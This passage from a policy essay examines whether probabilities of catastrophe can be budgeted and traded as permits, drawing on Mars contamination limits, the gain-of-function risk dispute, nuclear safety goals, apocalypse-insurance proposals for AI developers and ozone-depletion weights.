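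Butler and Finelli reached similarly discouraging figures for aircraft software. To check a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, engineers would expect to test one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Testing would still take too long if they fixed errors along the way. Extrapolating from test data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last error that mattered would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the difficulty of demonstrating extremely high reliability by such testing is also recognised in IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety.

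The testing time falls sharply if a system handles few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than it operates. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years become 1.3 years. Faster testing helps when engineers can simulate everything that matters and can recognise a failure. It helps much less with a new pathogen or a new kind of AI system, where the main worry is a kind of failure nobody has thought to simulate.

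### When the calculation is wrong

Where trials are impossible, scientists can calculate a risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

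The second term covers the possibility that the argument is flawed. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, so the real risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had around 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000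 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held, but the physicists hadn't known that when they switched the collider on.

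This makes very small risks almost impossible to trade. With the same chances of a flaw and of a resulting disaster, a project with a calculated risk of one in a billion needs permits for 1.001 in a million, and a project with ten times that calculated risk needs permits for 1.01 in a million. Nearly all of each requirement comes from the regulator's opinion of the project's report.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar criticism of low-probability estimates in general. It notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on global catastrophic risks. An estimate that small shows only that the danger is negligible if the physics behind it is right.

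Ord and colleagues think the problem can be reduced. Two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than either one alone. If a theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, scientists can check those predictions against experience. The correction matters less for more probable risks, where it might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, argues that managing risk unavoidably involves imprecise and contested expert probabilities, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reason to use rough estimates when deciding whether to proceed, since an estimate can be badly wrong and still be on the correct side of the threshold for acceptable risk. Permit trading needs more accurate estimates, because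 every trade relies on the ratio between two of them. A government would also be unlikely to sell permits for a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk budgets it might accept are mostly much smaller, in the range where errors in the calculation matter most.

### Who estimates the risk?

Letting firms estimate their own risks would reward optimism, even though they know their projects best. Suppose ten firms plan independent projects with a true risk of 1 per cent each, and each firm sincerely estimates its risk at 0.1 per cent. They would hold permits for a total risk of about 1 per cent while creating one of 9.6 per cent. Even if most firms estimated correctly, the optimists could run more projects, because each would require a tenth as many permits.

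*Secondary Risk Markets*, an online post about insuring rare disasters, connects this with the "unilateralist's curse": when several people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she will break it, and Carol thinks 9 per cent. Alice buys insurance from Bob for $51, and Carol's doubts don't affect the price. The post proposes requiring Bob to offer side bets on the camera, so that he and Carol might settle on a price of 7 per cent. If Alice then had to pay $70 and the photographs were worth only $60 to her, she would not borrow the camera.

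The remedy has two weaknesses when the stakes are higher. Carol's bets give her a reason to break the camera. And nobody who correctly bets on human extinction will be alive to collect, so pessimists have no reason to take part. The post concedes the second point and suggests relying on ordinary liability and insurance for questions that can be settled in the short term.

Firms may also lie about their risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, tries to deal with this in a proposal for government cover, under which AI developers would pay a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey, mostly of independent experts. Developers would also take part, but the government could exclude a developer's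 own answer when calculating its fee.

The survey would pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under its assumptions, experts do best by answering honestly if enough others do, and they can be paid without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Trout acknowledges that respondents could collude and that the method needs more testing. Even when experts report what they believe, the method cannot correct a mistake they all share.

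Auctions create another problem, even when nobody lies. Suppose two firms each expect to earn $10 billion from a project. One thinks its project carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the other thinks its project carries a 1 per cent risk. The first can pay up to $100 billion per percentage point of risk, and the second only $10 billion. If the two projects are equally dangerous, the auction favours the firm that has underestimated the danger.

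If both firms estimate correctly, the permits still go to the firm with the largest private gain per unit of risk, whose project may not be the one with the largest public benefit. A firm that stands to gain $5 billion from a weapon would outbid one that stands to gain $1 billion from an equally risky vaccine, even if the vaccine were worth another $50 billion to everyone else. The mismatch is worse if the government sells one permit per project regardless of danger. *Secondary Risk Markets* discusses a hypothetical auction of three permits a year to train AI systems, and objects that it would favour whoever expected to make the most money over whoever seemed least likely to fail.

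### Risk contracts

In 2016, the online post *Risk Contracts* proposed a market in the chance of destroying the world, modelled on carbon trading. Its author called the idea "crackpot" but gave it specific rules. A holder might, for example, start with a budget of 5 × 10^−12, or one chance in 200 billion, and deduct the probability that each action will destroy the world. Subtraction is enough unless the actions are highly correlated. Anyone who creates a new intelligent agent must give it part of the budget. A holder who transfers part of the budget must first deduct the chance that the recipient will break the contract, because any breach counts as destroying the world.

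The last rule would stop almost all trade. A seller with the example budget would have to put the chance of the buyer breaching the contract below 1 in 200 billion, and nobody could justify that much confidence in another person or company. With a more realistic 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach, the seller would need a budget 200 million times larger just to make the transfer. Without the rule, however, permits could pass from careful holders to careless ones at no extra charge.

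One reader objected that carbon emissions are easy to measure, whereas nobody can measure a chance of destroying the world to one part in a trillion. The author replied that permit holders would need only an upper limit on the risk. Engineers who knew how much each safeguard reduced the risk could work out how many to install, as the author believed rocket engineers do when deciding how many spare components to carry.

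The same reader asked why anyone should have a budget when comparing the costs and benefits of each action ought to give the right answer. The author replied that this fails when many people act separately. If 1,000 people each took an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world because they thought a large personal gain justified it, the world would have a 63 per cent chance of ending. This is a sound argument for limiting the total risk, but a limit does not have to be tradable or expressed as a probability.

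The reader also objected that the budget should refill because someone who survives a risk has lost nothing, just as a player who survives a round of Russian roulette still has their whole future. The author answered that a holder should deduct the risk when taking it, since it removes a fraction of all possible futures. The author is right if the limit is on total risk over a century, because restoring the budget after each safe year would allow the same risk every year.

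Another critic pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models had shown little risk. He argued that when a model sets the price of risk, people take less of the risk it includes and often more of the risk it leaves out. The author thought some calculation was still better than refusing to discuss any chance of extinction.

### Apocalypse insurance

*Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) proposed putting a price on the risk instead of setting a budget for it. AI companies would have to buy insurance against destroying the world, with premiums high enough to make reckless behaviour unaffordable. An ordinary insurer would sell this cover very cheaply, because it would never have to pay a claim. The companies would therefore pay the people they endanger, in advance, for permission to do so.

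Paying in advance solves the problem of compensating the dead, but somebody still has to estimate the risk. One commenter took a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 times its annual output and spread the payments over 77 years. This gave a premium of about $100 billion a year for the whole industry, which the commenter noted left out the value of human lives. Including them could raise the price enough to amount to a ban, even if the technology was much more likely to bring enormous benefits than to destroy the world.

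The same commenter said an AI company could exploit a loophole by offering to pay with a share of the wealth its technology might create, then carrying on as before. Another commenter said that probabilities depend on the information people have, so there is no objective figure to base a contract on. This commenter added that some people would not accept a high risk of death for any sum. If everyone had to agree to the payment, a single refusal could block the project.

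So8res agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said it was never meant as a finished policy. Its purpose was to argue that imposing a risk without being able to pay for it is a kind of theft. The post expressed doubt that the world could organise such insurance, and supported a global halt to AI development enforced by states.

### Are conservative upper bounds enough?

The best reply to these objections combines two of the suggestions above. Independent experts, instead of the firms, would set a deliberately high upper bound on each project's risk, and the sum of the bounds would have to stay within the cap. Firms would then gain nothing by being optimistic about their own projects. If each bound is correct, the total risk cannot exceed their sum, even if the projects' risks are dependent. A regulator could therefore keep the total risk within the cap without knowing precise probabilities.

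Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates are "not enough". Choosing the most pessimistic values within a model gives no protection if the model is wrong. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, almost twice their highest estimate, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Experts can add a margin for unknown errors, but they have to guess how large it should be.

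Upper bounds on risk make poor units for trade even when they are correct. Suppose two projects each have an upper bound of 1 per cent, but the true risk is 0.01 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second. If the first sells its permits to a third project with the same bound and a true risk of 1 per cent, the total true risk nearly doubles while the number of permits stays the same. The total is still within the cap, as the government promised, but firms cannot tell from the permit price which project is more dangerous.

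Bounds based on safe trials mostly measure how often an activity has been tried. Under the rule of three, an activity with 300 safe trials has a bound of 1 per cent, and one with 30,000 has a bound of 0.01 per cent. The first would need 100 times as many permits even if it was safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the total more pessimistic than the stated confidence level implies, and can make comparisons inconsistent. Ten activities with 3,000 safe trials each would have a combined bound of 1 per cent for one further trial of each. If the regulator counted them as one activity with 30,000 safe trials, the bound for the same ten further trials would be 0.1 per cent.

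*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds may backfire in later decisions, and recommends making a candid estimate from all available information. Such estimates would improve comparisons between projects. But when there have been no events, the estimate depends heavily on what the experts believed beforehand, and firms would have a strong incentive to dispute every figure.

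Conservative bounds can therefore support a cap, but they are least useful for the new technologies that a government might most want to cap. If the total risk budget is 1 in 10,000 and safe trials are the only evidence, a single use of any activity with fewer than 30,000 safe trials would need more permits than exist. The permit system would then forbid every new activity, including the trials that might have shown it to be safe.

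## What happened when regulators tried to budget a probability of disaster?

From the late 1960s until 1984, space agencies worked under an international limit on the total probability of contaminating another planet with microbes from Earth. Officials divided this risk budget among countries and then among missions. Contamination threatened science rather than human life, but it was irreversible, because microbes that spread on Mars could destroy any Martian life or make it impossible to identify. Scientists have also estimated the risk that research to make viruses more transmissible could kill millions of people, but the US government responded by pausing the research instead of setting a risk budget.

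### A budget for contaminating Mars

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation, began with limits on individual spacecraft. In 1964 it accepted a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a lander would carry even one live organism, and 3 in 100,000 on the chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would hit the planet by accident (decision reproduced in Stabekis, 2017, *COSPAR Policy Development Process*). These limits did not restrict the total risk, which would grow with the number of missions.

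In 1969 COSPAR accepted a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the total probability that Mars, or any other planet important to the search for life, would be contaminated during the "period of biological exploration". COSPAR assumed that this period would last 20 years, ending in 1988, and include 100 missions, so the limit averaged 1 in 100,000 per mission.

NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of the agency's planetary protection work, gives the national shares as 4.4 in 10,000 each for the United States and the Soviet Union, and 1.2 in 10,000 for all other countries together. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, taking into account the type of spacecraft and the number of similar flights expected. A contractor, Exotech, kept track of the risk from past flights and the allocations for future ones.

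According to Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, the division of the risk budget generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. Flybys and orbiters could often meet their limits with reliable guidance systems, without the expensive decontamination that landers needed. An official made this comparison for the missions, whereas in a permit system each mission would have made it by deciding whether to buy permits or clean its spacecraft.

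The officer could also revise the allocations. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, initially received 7.2 in 100,000 each. The officer raised their combined allocation from 14.4 to 20 in 100,000 after Mariner flights to Mars succeeded.

### How engineers calculated a mission's risk

Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981), in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, give one of the formulas that missions used:

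P(c) = Σ N × P(vt) × P(uv) × P(a) × P(sa) × P(r) × P(g)

P(c) is the probability of contamination. N is the number of live microbes in one part of the spacecraft at launch, after any decontamination. The next five terms are the probabilities that a microbe survives the vacuum and temperatures of space, survives ultraviolet radiation, reaches the planet, survives entry into the atmosphere, and escapes from the spacecraft. P(g) is the probability that it then grows and multiplies. Engineers calculated this for each source of microbes and added the results.

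Researchers could test some of these terms by experiment. To find out whether microbes could survive inside a rocket engine, engineers put a measured quantity into several types of engine, fired the engines into a test chamber and counted the survivors. The 22 firings helped NASA judge whether it had to sterilise a five-ton engine that would operate near Mars. Other researchers fired tiny particles at contaminated spacecraft materials to learn how many microbes a micrometeoroid would knock loose.

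Microbes sealed inside components were harder to count. Estimates ranged from fewer than 1 to more than 1,000 per cubic centimetre, so a lander like Viking might carry anywhere from 100,000 to 1 billion microbes. According to NASA's history, the time needed to sterilise the lander with heat was therefore uncertain by more than 20 hours. The heat could also damage the spacecraft, so engineers had to test or redesign even ordinary parts such as resistors and batteries.

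The estimate of P(g), the probability of growth, could matter more than all this work. Suppose a lander starts with 300,000 microbes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the Martian surface alive and escaping from the spacecraft, so that about 300 do. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, recommended a P(g) of 1 in 10,000 for Mars. At that figure, the mission's calculated risk would be 3 per cent, or 300 times an allocation of 1 in 10,000. To meet the allocation, engineers would have to reduce the initial number of microbes to 1,000. If P(g) were 1 in 10 billion instead, the original 300,000 microbes would use less than a thousandth of the allocation, and the lander would need no decontamination.

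### One planet, many microbes

The formula treated each microbe as an independent trial. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that much of the uncertainty was about Mars itself. If scientists learned that the first 299 microbes had died, they would have good reason to think conditions on Mars were hostile and the last one would die too.

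Harrison and North considered an extreme case in which there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe will spread, and otherwise none can survive. The risk is then 1 in 10,000 whether the spacecraft releases one microbe or 300. Cleaning the spacecraft until it released only three would reduce the calculated risk from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent and appear to free a large part of the mission's risk budget for other missions, but the real risk would remain 0.01 per cent.

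Harrison and North thought the truth lay between this case and full independence. They also described how the formula might underestimate the danger. A crash could release many microbes that would otherwise have stayed sealed inside the spacecraft, and could leave them far from the planned landing site, perhaps in a place with liquid water. The number released and the chance of growth would then rise together, but the formula used separate estimates for them.

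The missions' risks were linked in the same way, because they all depended on whether Earth microbes could grow on Mars. So reducing one mission's risk did not necessarily offset an equal increase in another's.

### The estimate that removed the need for decontamination

Viking greatly increased what scientists knew about Mars. Its instruments found no organic compounds in the soil samples, and its results suggested that the soil contained a strong oxidising agent. In 1978 the Space Science Board recommended new growth probabilities for Mars and the outer planets. Barengoltz and colleagues worked out what they would mean for typical spacecraft:

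| Place | Probability that a microbe would grow | Precautions implied |
|---|---|---|
| Martian polar caps | 1 in 10 million | Decontamination |
| Below the Martian surface, away from the poles | 1 in 100 million | Decontamination |
| Martian surface, away from the poles | Less than 1 in 10 billion | Clean assembly |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune | Less than 1 in 100 trillion | None |

The figure for the outer planets was so low that a spacecraft could carry 100 times the usual number of microbes and still stay within any existing allocation. Missions to these planets therefore needed no decontamination to comply (Sterns, 1999, *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology*), even though the permitted total was still 1 in 1,000.

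The board's committee had concluded that the chance of growth on the outer planets was effectively zero. Barengoltz and colleagues explain that the committee proposed a number only because NASA had to show mathematically that each mission met its allocation. The committee objected to the whole exercise because it thought nobody could assign a meaningful probability to growth without knowing which microbes would arrive, how many, and what conditions they would meet. It still "reluctantly" supplied figures for Mars.

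The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reports that estimates of P(g) varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978. Some of that variation reflected new evidence about Mars. But a budget of exactly 1 in 1,000 means little if one input to the calculation can change that much.

COSPAR based its recommendations on more than the calculation. In 1976 it had already described the chance that microbes would grow on the outer planets as extremely low, yet it recommended clean rooms comparable to Viking's for every mission there. One reason was that contamination could interfere with research into how organic chemicals form even if no microbe grew, a harm the budget did not include.

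Sterns questions whether relaxing the rules was prudent. She argues that Viking's search for life was inconclusive, and that a microbe able to survive on another planet might affect life there unpredictably, even if scientists thought it unlikely to grow. Barengoltz and colleagues reply, in effect, that the original policy was overcautious because so little was known about the planets when it was written. They thought in 1981 that a decade of exploration justified fewer restrictions.

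Strict rules could also limit what scientists learned. After a series of failures in Ranger, the first American lunar project, critics partly blamed sterilisation. In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell used a model that counted losses from both contamination and failure to collect data, and found evidence that the requirements might be too strict. COSPAR's budget covered only contamination, so a mission could comply even if sterilisation made its instruments fail.

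### Why the shares did not become permits

No country is known to have sold or lent any of its share. Officials moved risk between missions within the American programme by administrative decision, without a price or a buyer. The case shows that states can agree on a total probability and divide it, but it provides no evidence about how firms or governments would behave if they could profit from selling unused risk.

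A country that needed more room in its budget also had more to gain from a lower estimate of the probability of microbial growth than from buying another country's share. Buying the entire Soviet share would only have doubled the United States' share, while the recommended probability of growth on most of the Martian surface fell by a factor of at least a million between 1970 and 1978.

The shares were not enforceable property rights either. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that COSPAR's guidance is not legally binding on states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination but sets no numerical limit. COSPAR asked its members to report their sterilisation procedures and calculations within six months after launch, when it was too late to stop the mission.

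American researchers could make their own estimates of Soviet risks. In 1966 Schalkowsky examined the Soviet probe Venus 3 in *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, relying partly on a magazine report on Soviet Venus probes. *Planetary Contamination II*, an article from the same decade, argued that American policy had to account for what other countries were doing. If Soviet spacecraft had already carried many microbes to a planet, stricter American rules could make missions much more expensive without much reducing the chance of contamination. The article compared the problem to radioactive fallout from nuclear tests.

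Countries have nevertheless followed COSPAR's guidance for decades without serious disputes. The National Academies attribute this partly to the small number of countries involved, American leadership and a lack of private missions that raised contamination concerns. These conditions would be hard to reproduce for a profitable technology with many developers.

### Categories instead of a total

In 1984 COSPAR replaced the 1 in 1,000 limit with five categories of mission, following a proposal from NASA. The categories depend on the destination and on what the spacecraft will do there:

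- Category I covers places of no direct interest to research on the origin of life and imposes no requirements.
- Category II covers places where contamination is only a remote concern and requires documentation.
- Category III is mainly for flybys and orbiters of places such as Mars. Its requirements include clean rooms and flight paths that make an accidental impact unlikely.
- Category IV is mainly for landers and probes at such places. It adds a count of the microbes on board and, where necessary, decontamination.
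- Category V covers missions that return to Earth. If a sample might contain life, a destructive impact on return is absolutely prohibited, and the sample must stay contained.

Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* emphasises that the new rules removed the overall limit on contamination. A mission no longer needed a share of a total that depended on forecasts of future flights. Those forecasts had been poor. COSPAR had assumed 100 missions by 1988, but by 1981 planners had postponed further exploration of Mars until the 1990s. Under the new rules, however, the combined risk can keep growing even if every mission meets its own requirements.

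COSPAR later based its rules for Mars landers on the number of microbes they carry. Since 1994, a lander that does not look for living organisms has had to be at least as clean as Viking was before its final sterilisation, which corresponds to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. A lander that does look for them must match Viking after sterilisation, which is equivalent to about 30 spores.

Engineers can estimate the number of spores without deciding whether they would grow on Mars. But the National Research Council warns that a fixed spore limit meant to keep the risk of contamination low still implies some assumption about growth. The standard test also relies on laboratory cultures, which can miss as many as 99 per cent of the microbes in a population.

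Some of the rules kept probabilities. To be exempt from the strictest limits on microbes, a Mars orbiter must have at least a 99 per cent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95 per cent chance of staying there for 50 years. These probabilities depend mostly on orbital mechanics and how reliable the equipment is, which engineers understand much better than the biology of Mars.

### Two estimates of an escaped virus

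In 2011 two research groups, one led by the virologist Ron Fouchier, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu capable of spreading through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Supporters hoped such experiments would help scientists recognise dangerous viruses in nature, while critics feared an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited developing pathogens as weapons, so the dispute was about research with peaceful aims.

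*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, 2014) estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. It started from American records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory each year. It put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Even the lower figure implies about one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years. The paper then multiplied the probability of a pandemic by the number of people it might kill.

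Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that the American records were a poor guide to his laboratory because none of the four infections involved a virus. He also took into account additional safeguards, including specialised facilities, trained and vaccinated staff, and measures to treat and isolate anyone infected.

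The two sides' figures for the chance of a pandemic therefore differ by a factor of at least 3 million. A regulator who accepted a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year could allow one laboratory to do this work under Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, and more than 3 million under Fouchier's. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about the chance that a worker becomes infected and passes the virus on, not about how many people a pandemic would kill.

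Fouchier had good reason to consider the safeguards at his own laboratory, because an average across laboratories may not describe any one of them. But several safeguards can fail at once, for example when staff do not know that they are handling a dangerous virus. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

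As with the collider's safety analysis, even a small chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong would outweigh the risk he estimated. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that his argument is wrong and that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, about 330 times his estimate.

### Pricing the research or pausing it

*Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed making those who fund or carry out the research pay for its expected harm. One method would require laboratories to buy liability insurance. Another would have independent experts estimate the risk, so that funders could add the expected damage to the project's cost. A funder would then support an experiment only if it seemed worth the full cost. Laboratories would also have a financial reason to use safer methods.

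This approach requires a regulator to estimate the risk, but not to value the scientific benefits, which funders already judge when they award grants. At $9 million for each expected death, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure would add $18 billion a year to the cost of running a laboratory, which would amount to a ban. On Fouchier's figure, a pandemic that killed a billion people would account for about 0.03 expected deaths a year, and the charge would be about $270,000, which many large research programmes could pay. Insurance would not settle the disagreement, because no insurer could pay for a billion deaths and laboratories would tend to choose whichever insurer had the lowest estimate of the risk.

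In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government instead paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It commissioned a study that quantified the risks but described the benefits only qualitatively. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced case-by-case reviews of proposed projects. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

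President Donald Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, again paused federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until officials had written a new policy. It also directed agencies to end funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

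Neither pause required agreement on a probability. Officials only had to decide whether an experiment belonged to the restricted group, though researchers could still argue about the definition. But the government had only made its funding conditional, which is weaker than a ban. Researchers with private or foreign money could continue unless another law stopped them, and the order called for officials to develop a separate strategy for research without federal funding.

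Neither pause created a fixed number of permitted experiments that laboratories could trade, so the American experience cannot show whether trading would have moved the work to safer laboratories or to those with the most optimistic risk estimates. But the dispute between Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier shows that a regulator would have had no agreed way to decide how many permits each laboratory needed.

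### Safety goals for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators use numerical limits on risk without a market or an overall budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes. It adopted a similar goal for deaths from cancer. Regulators also use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation.

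These goals apply to each plant separately. If 100 reactors each met the benchmark exactly and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1 per cent a year. Building another 100 would raise it to about 2 per cent, and every reactor would still meet the benchmark. A budget for total risk would prevent that increase or require existing plants to become safer.

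These estimates rest on more evidence than estimates of microbial growth on Mars. Pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough to count, and engineers can calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. But the calculations can miss a single cause of several failures. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and all three melted down. Together with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that made five severe core accidents at commercial power reactors in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 3,000. Counting Fukushima as one event gives one in 5,000. These reactors varied widely in design and regulation, so neither figure is a fair test of the American benchmark, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on whether failures are treated as separate.

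A plant that is safer than the goal cannot sell the difference to a more dangerous plant. Such a sale could keep the total probability of an accident constant, but it would raise the risk for people living near the buyer, and the seller's extra safety would do little to protect them.

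## What measurable quantity can be traded in place of risk?

A regulator who cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe can still count a related quantity, or proxy, such as tonnes of a chemical or the computing operations used to train an AI system. Trading permits for a proxy keeps the danger constant only if each unit does about the same harm whoever uses it. Ozone-depleting chemicals nearly meet this condition, but computing operations do not, partly because developers learn to do more with each operation every year.

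### What makes units interchangeable

Salzman and Ruhl (2001) point out in *Apples for Oranges* that environmental markets almost always trade a proxy for harm. The American acid rain market counted tons of sulphur dioxide leaving chimneys, because nobody could trade units of damage to lakes. Salzman and Ruhl ask whether a unit does the same harm regardless of its type and of where and when it is used.

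A scheme in Los Angeles had trouble with all of these. It let oil refineries avoid cutting their emissions of volatile organic compounds, which contribute to smog, if they bought and scrapped old cars. They scrapped more than 17,000. Critics said the scheme had in effect moved emissions once spread over 12,000 square miles to 20 square miles around four refineries, near two Latino communities. The permits also treated more than 600 compounds alike, although some, such as benzene, cause cancer. And the compounds add to smog only when sunlight and enough nitrogen oxides are present, so the harm from a ton depended on when it was released.

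According to Weisbach's *Regulatory Trading*, trading works best when the harm does not depend on the source, the regulator can measure the activity, firms' costs of reducing it vary widely, there are many buyers and sellers, and there is no strong moral objection or market failure. Carbon dioxide meets all five conditions.

Weisbach also considers trading in workplace safety, where the potential savings look enormous. Estimates of the cost per life saved under American safety rules range from about $100,000 to $78 billion. But one reason for regulating workplaces is that workers do not know how dangerous their workplaces are, and trading would let some become more dangerous than others. Publishing each firm's purchases of safety credits might help workers demand higher pay. It would help people exposed to a possible pandemic less, because they have no employer to bargain with.

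A regulator can restrict trade to make up for a poor proxy. It can divide the market into zones, forbid trades that push any location past a limit, or require a buyer to surrender extra permits where the harm is greater. Planners for Long Island Sound, where nitrogen from water treatment plants was depleting the oxygen, proposed exchange rates between zones based on how much each zone's discharges affected the worst area. But each zone makes the market smaller, and each exchange rate requires its own estimate. Salzman and Ruhl found that most markets use a simple unit because a more accurate one costs too much to calculate. They also note that a risk assessment can take months and produces a range, while a trade requires a single number immediately.

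Even a crude unit sometimes works. The acid rain market allowed trade across the whole country despite fears that this would concentrate pollution in some areas. That did not happen, because the Midwestern plants that caused the most concern were also the cheapest to clean up or replace. The regulator of a catastrophic technology could not count on the most dangerous projects also being the cheapest to stop.

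### How a risk weight works

A risk weight adjusts the number of permits for differences in danger:

permits owed = quantity × weight

Suppose activity A has a weight of 1 and activity B has a weight of 5. If one firm gives up 100 units of A, another can carry out 20 units of B. The total harm stays the same if a unit of B really is five times as harmful as a unit of A. If it is 20 times as harmful, the units of B cause four times as much harm as the units of A they replace.

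Trade depends only on the ratios between the weights. If the regulator underestimates every danger by half, the cap is too loose, but trading does not loosen it further. If the regulator underestimates the danger of one activity more than the others, a permit covers more harm in that activity than in any other, and firms have a financial reason to move into it. A weight can therefore be roughly right on average for existing activities and become badly wrong once trading begins.

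### Weights based on physics

Scientists can calculate a weight for each ozone-depleting chemical, called its ozone depletion potential. It compares the damage from a tonne of the chemical with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam, which has a weight of 1. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calculates the potential of long-lived gases from factors such as how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere, the mass of its molecule, how many chlorine or bromine atoms it contains, and how effectively bromine destroys ozone compared with chlorine. The location of the emissions hardly matters, because these gases mix through the atmosphere.

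The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, uses the weights to calculate each country's total. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty's counting rule, a country multiplies its production of each chemical by that chemical's weight and adds up the results within each group. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6 and CFC-12 has a weight of 1, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 count the same as 60 tonnes of CFC-12. Halons, which contain bromine and were used mainly in fire extinguishers, belong to a separate group, so a country cannot make up for producing too much halon by producing less CFC.

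Even these weights have changed. Scientists once thought a bromine atom was 45 times as effective as a chlorine atom at destroying ozone. NOAA's *Halocarbon Scenarios, ODPs, and GWPs* raised the figure to 60, which increased the estimated ozone depletion potentials of bromine compounds by a third. The three models behind the new figure gave results between 57 and 73.

The treaty's weights do not change with each new estimate, though members can adjust them after a scientific assessment, as the copy of the treaty published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, shows. OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a United Nations fact sheet, explains which values countries should use in their annual data reports. Fixed weights let producers plan, but they can allow harmful trades. The treaty's weights are 3 for halon-1211 and 10 for halon-1301, whereas scientists' estimates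 after the bromine revision were about 7 and 16. Under the treaty's weights, giving up 3 tonnes of halon-1301 would make room for 10 tonnes of halon-1211. On the newer estimates, that exchange would increase the damage by almost half.

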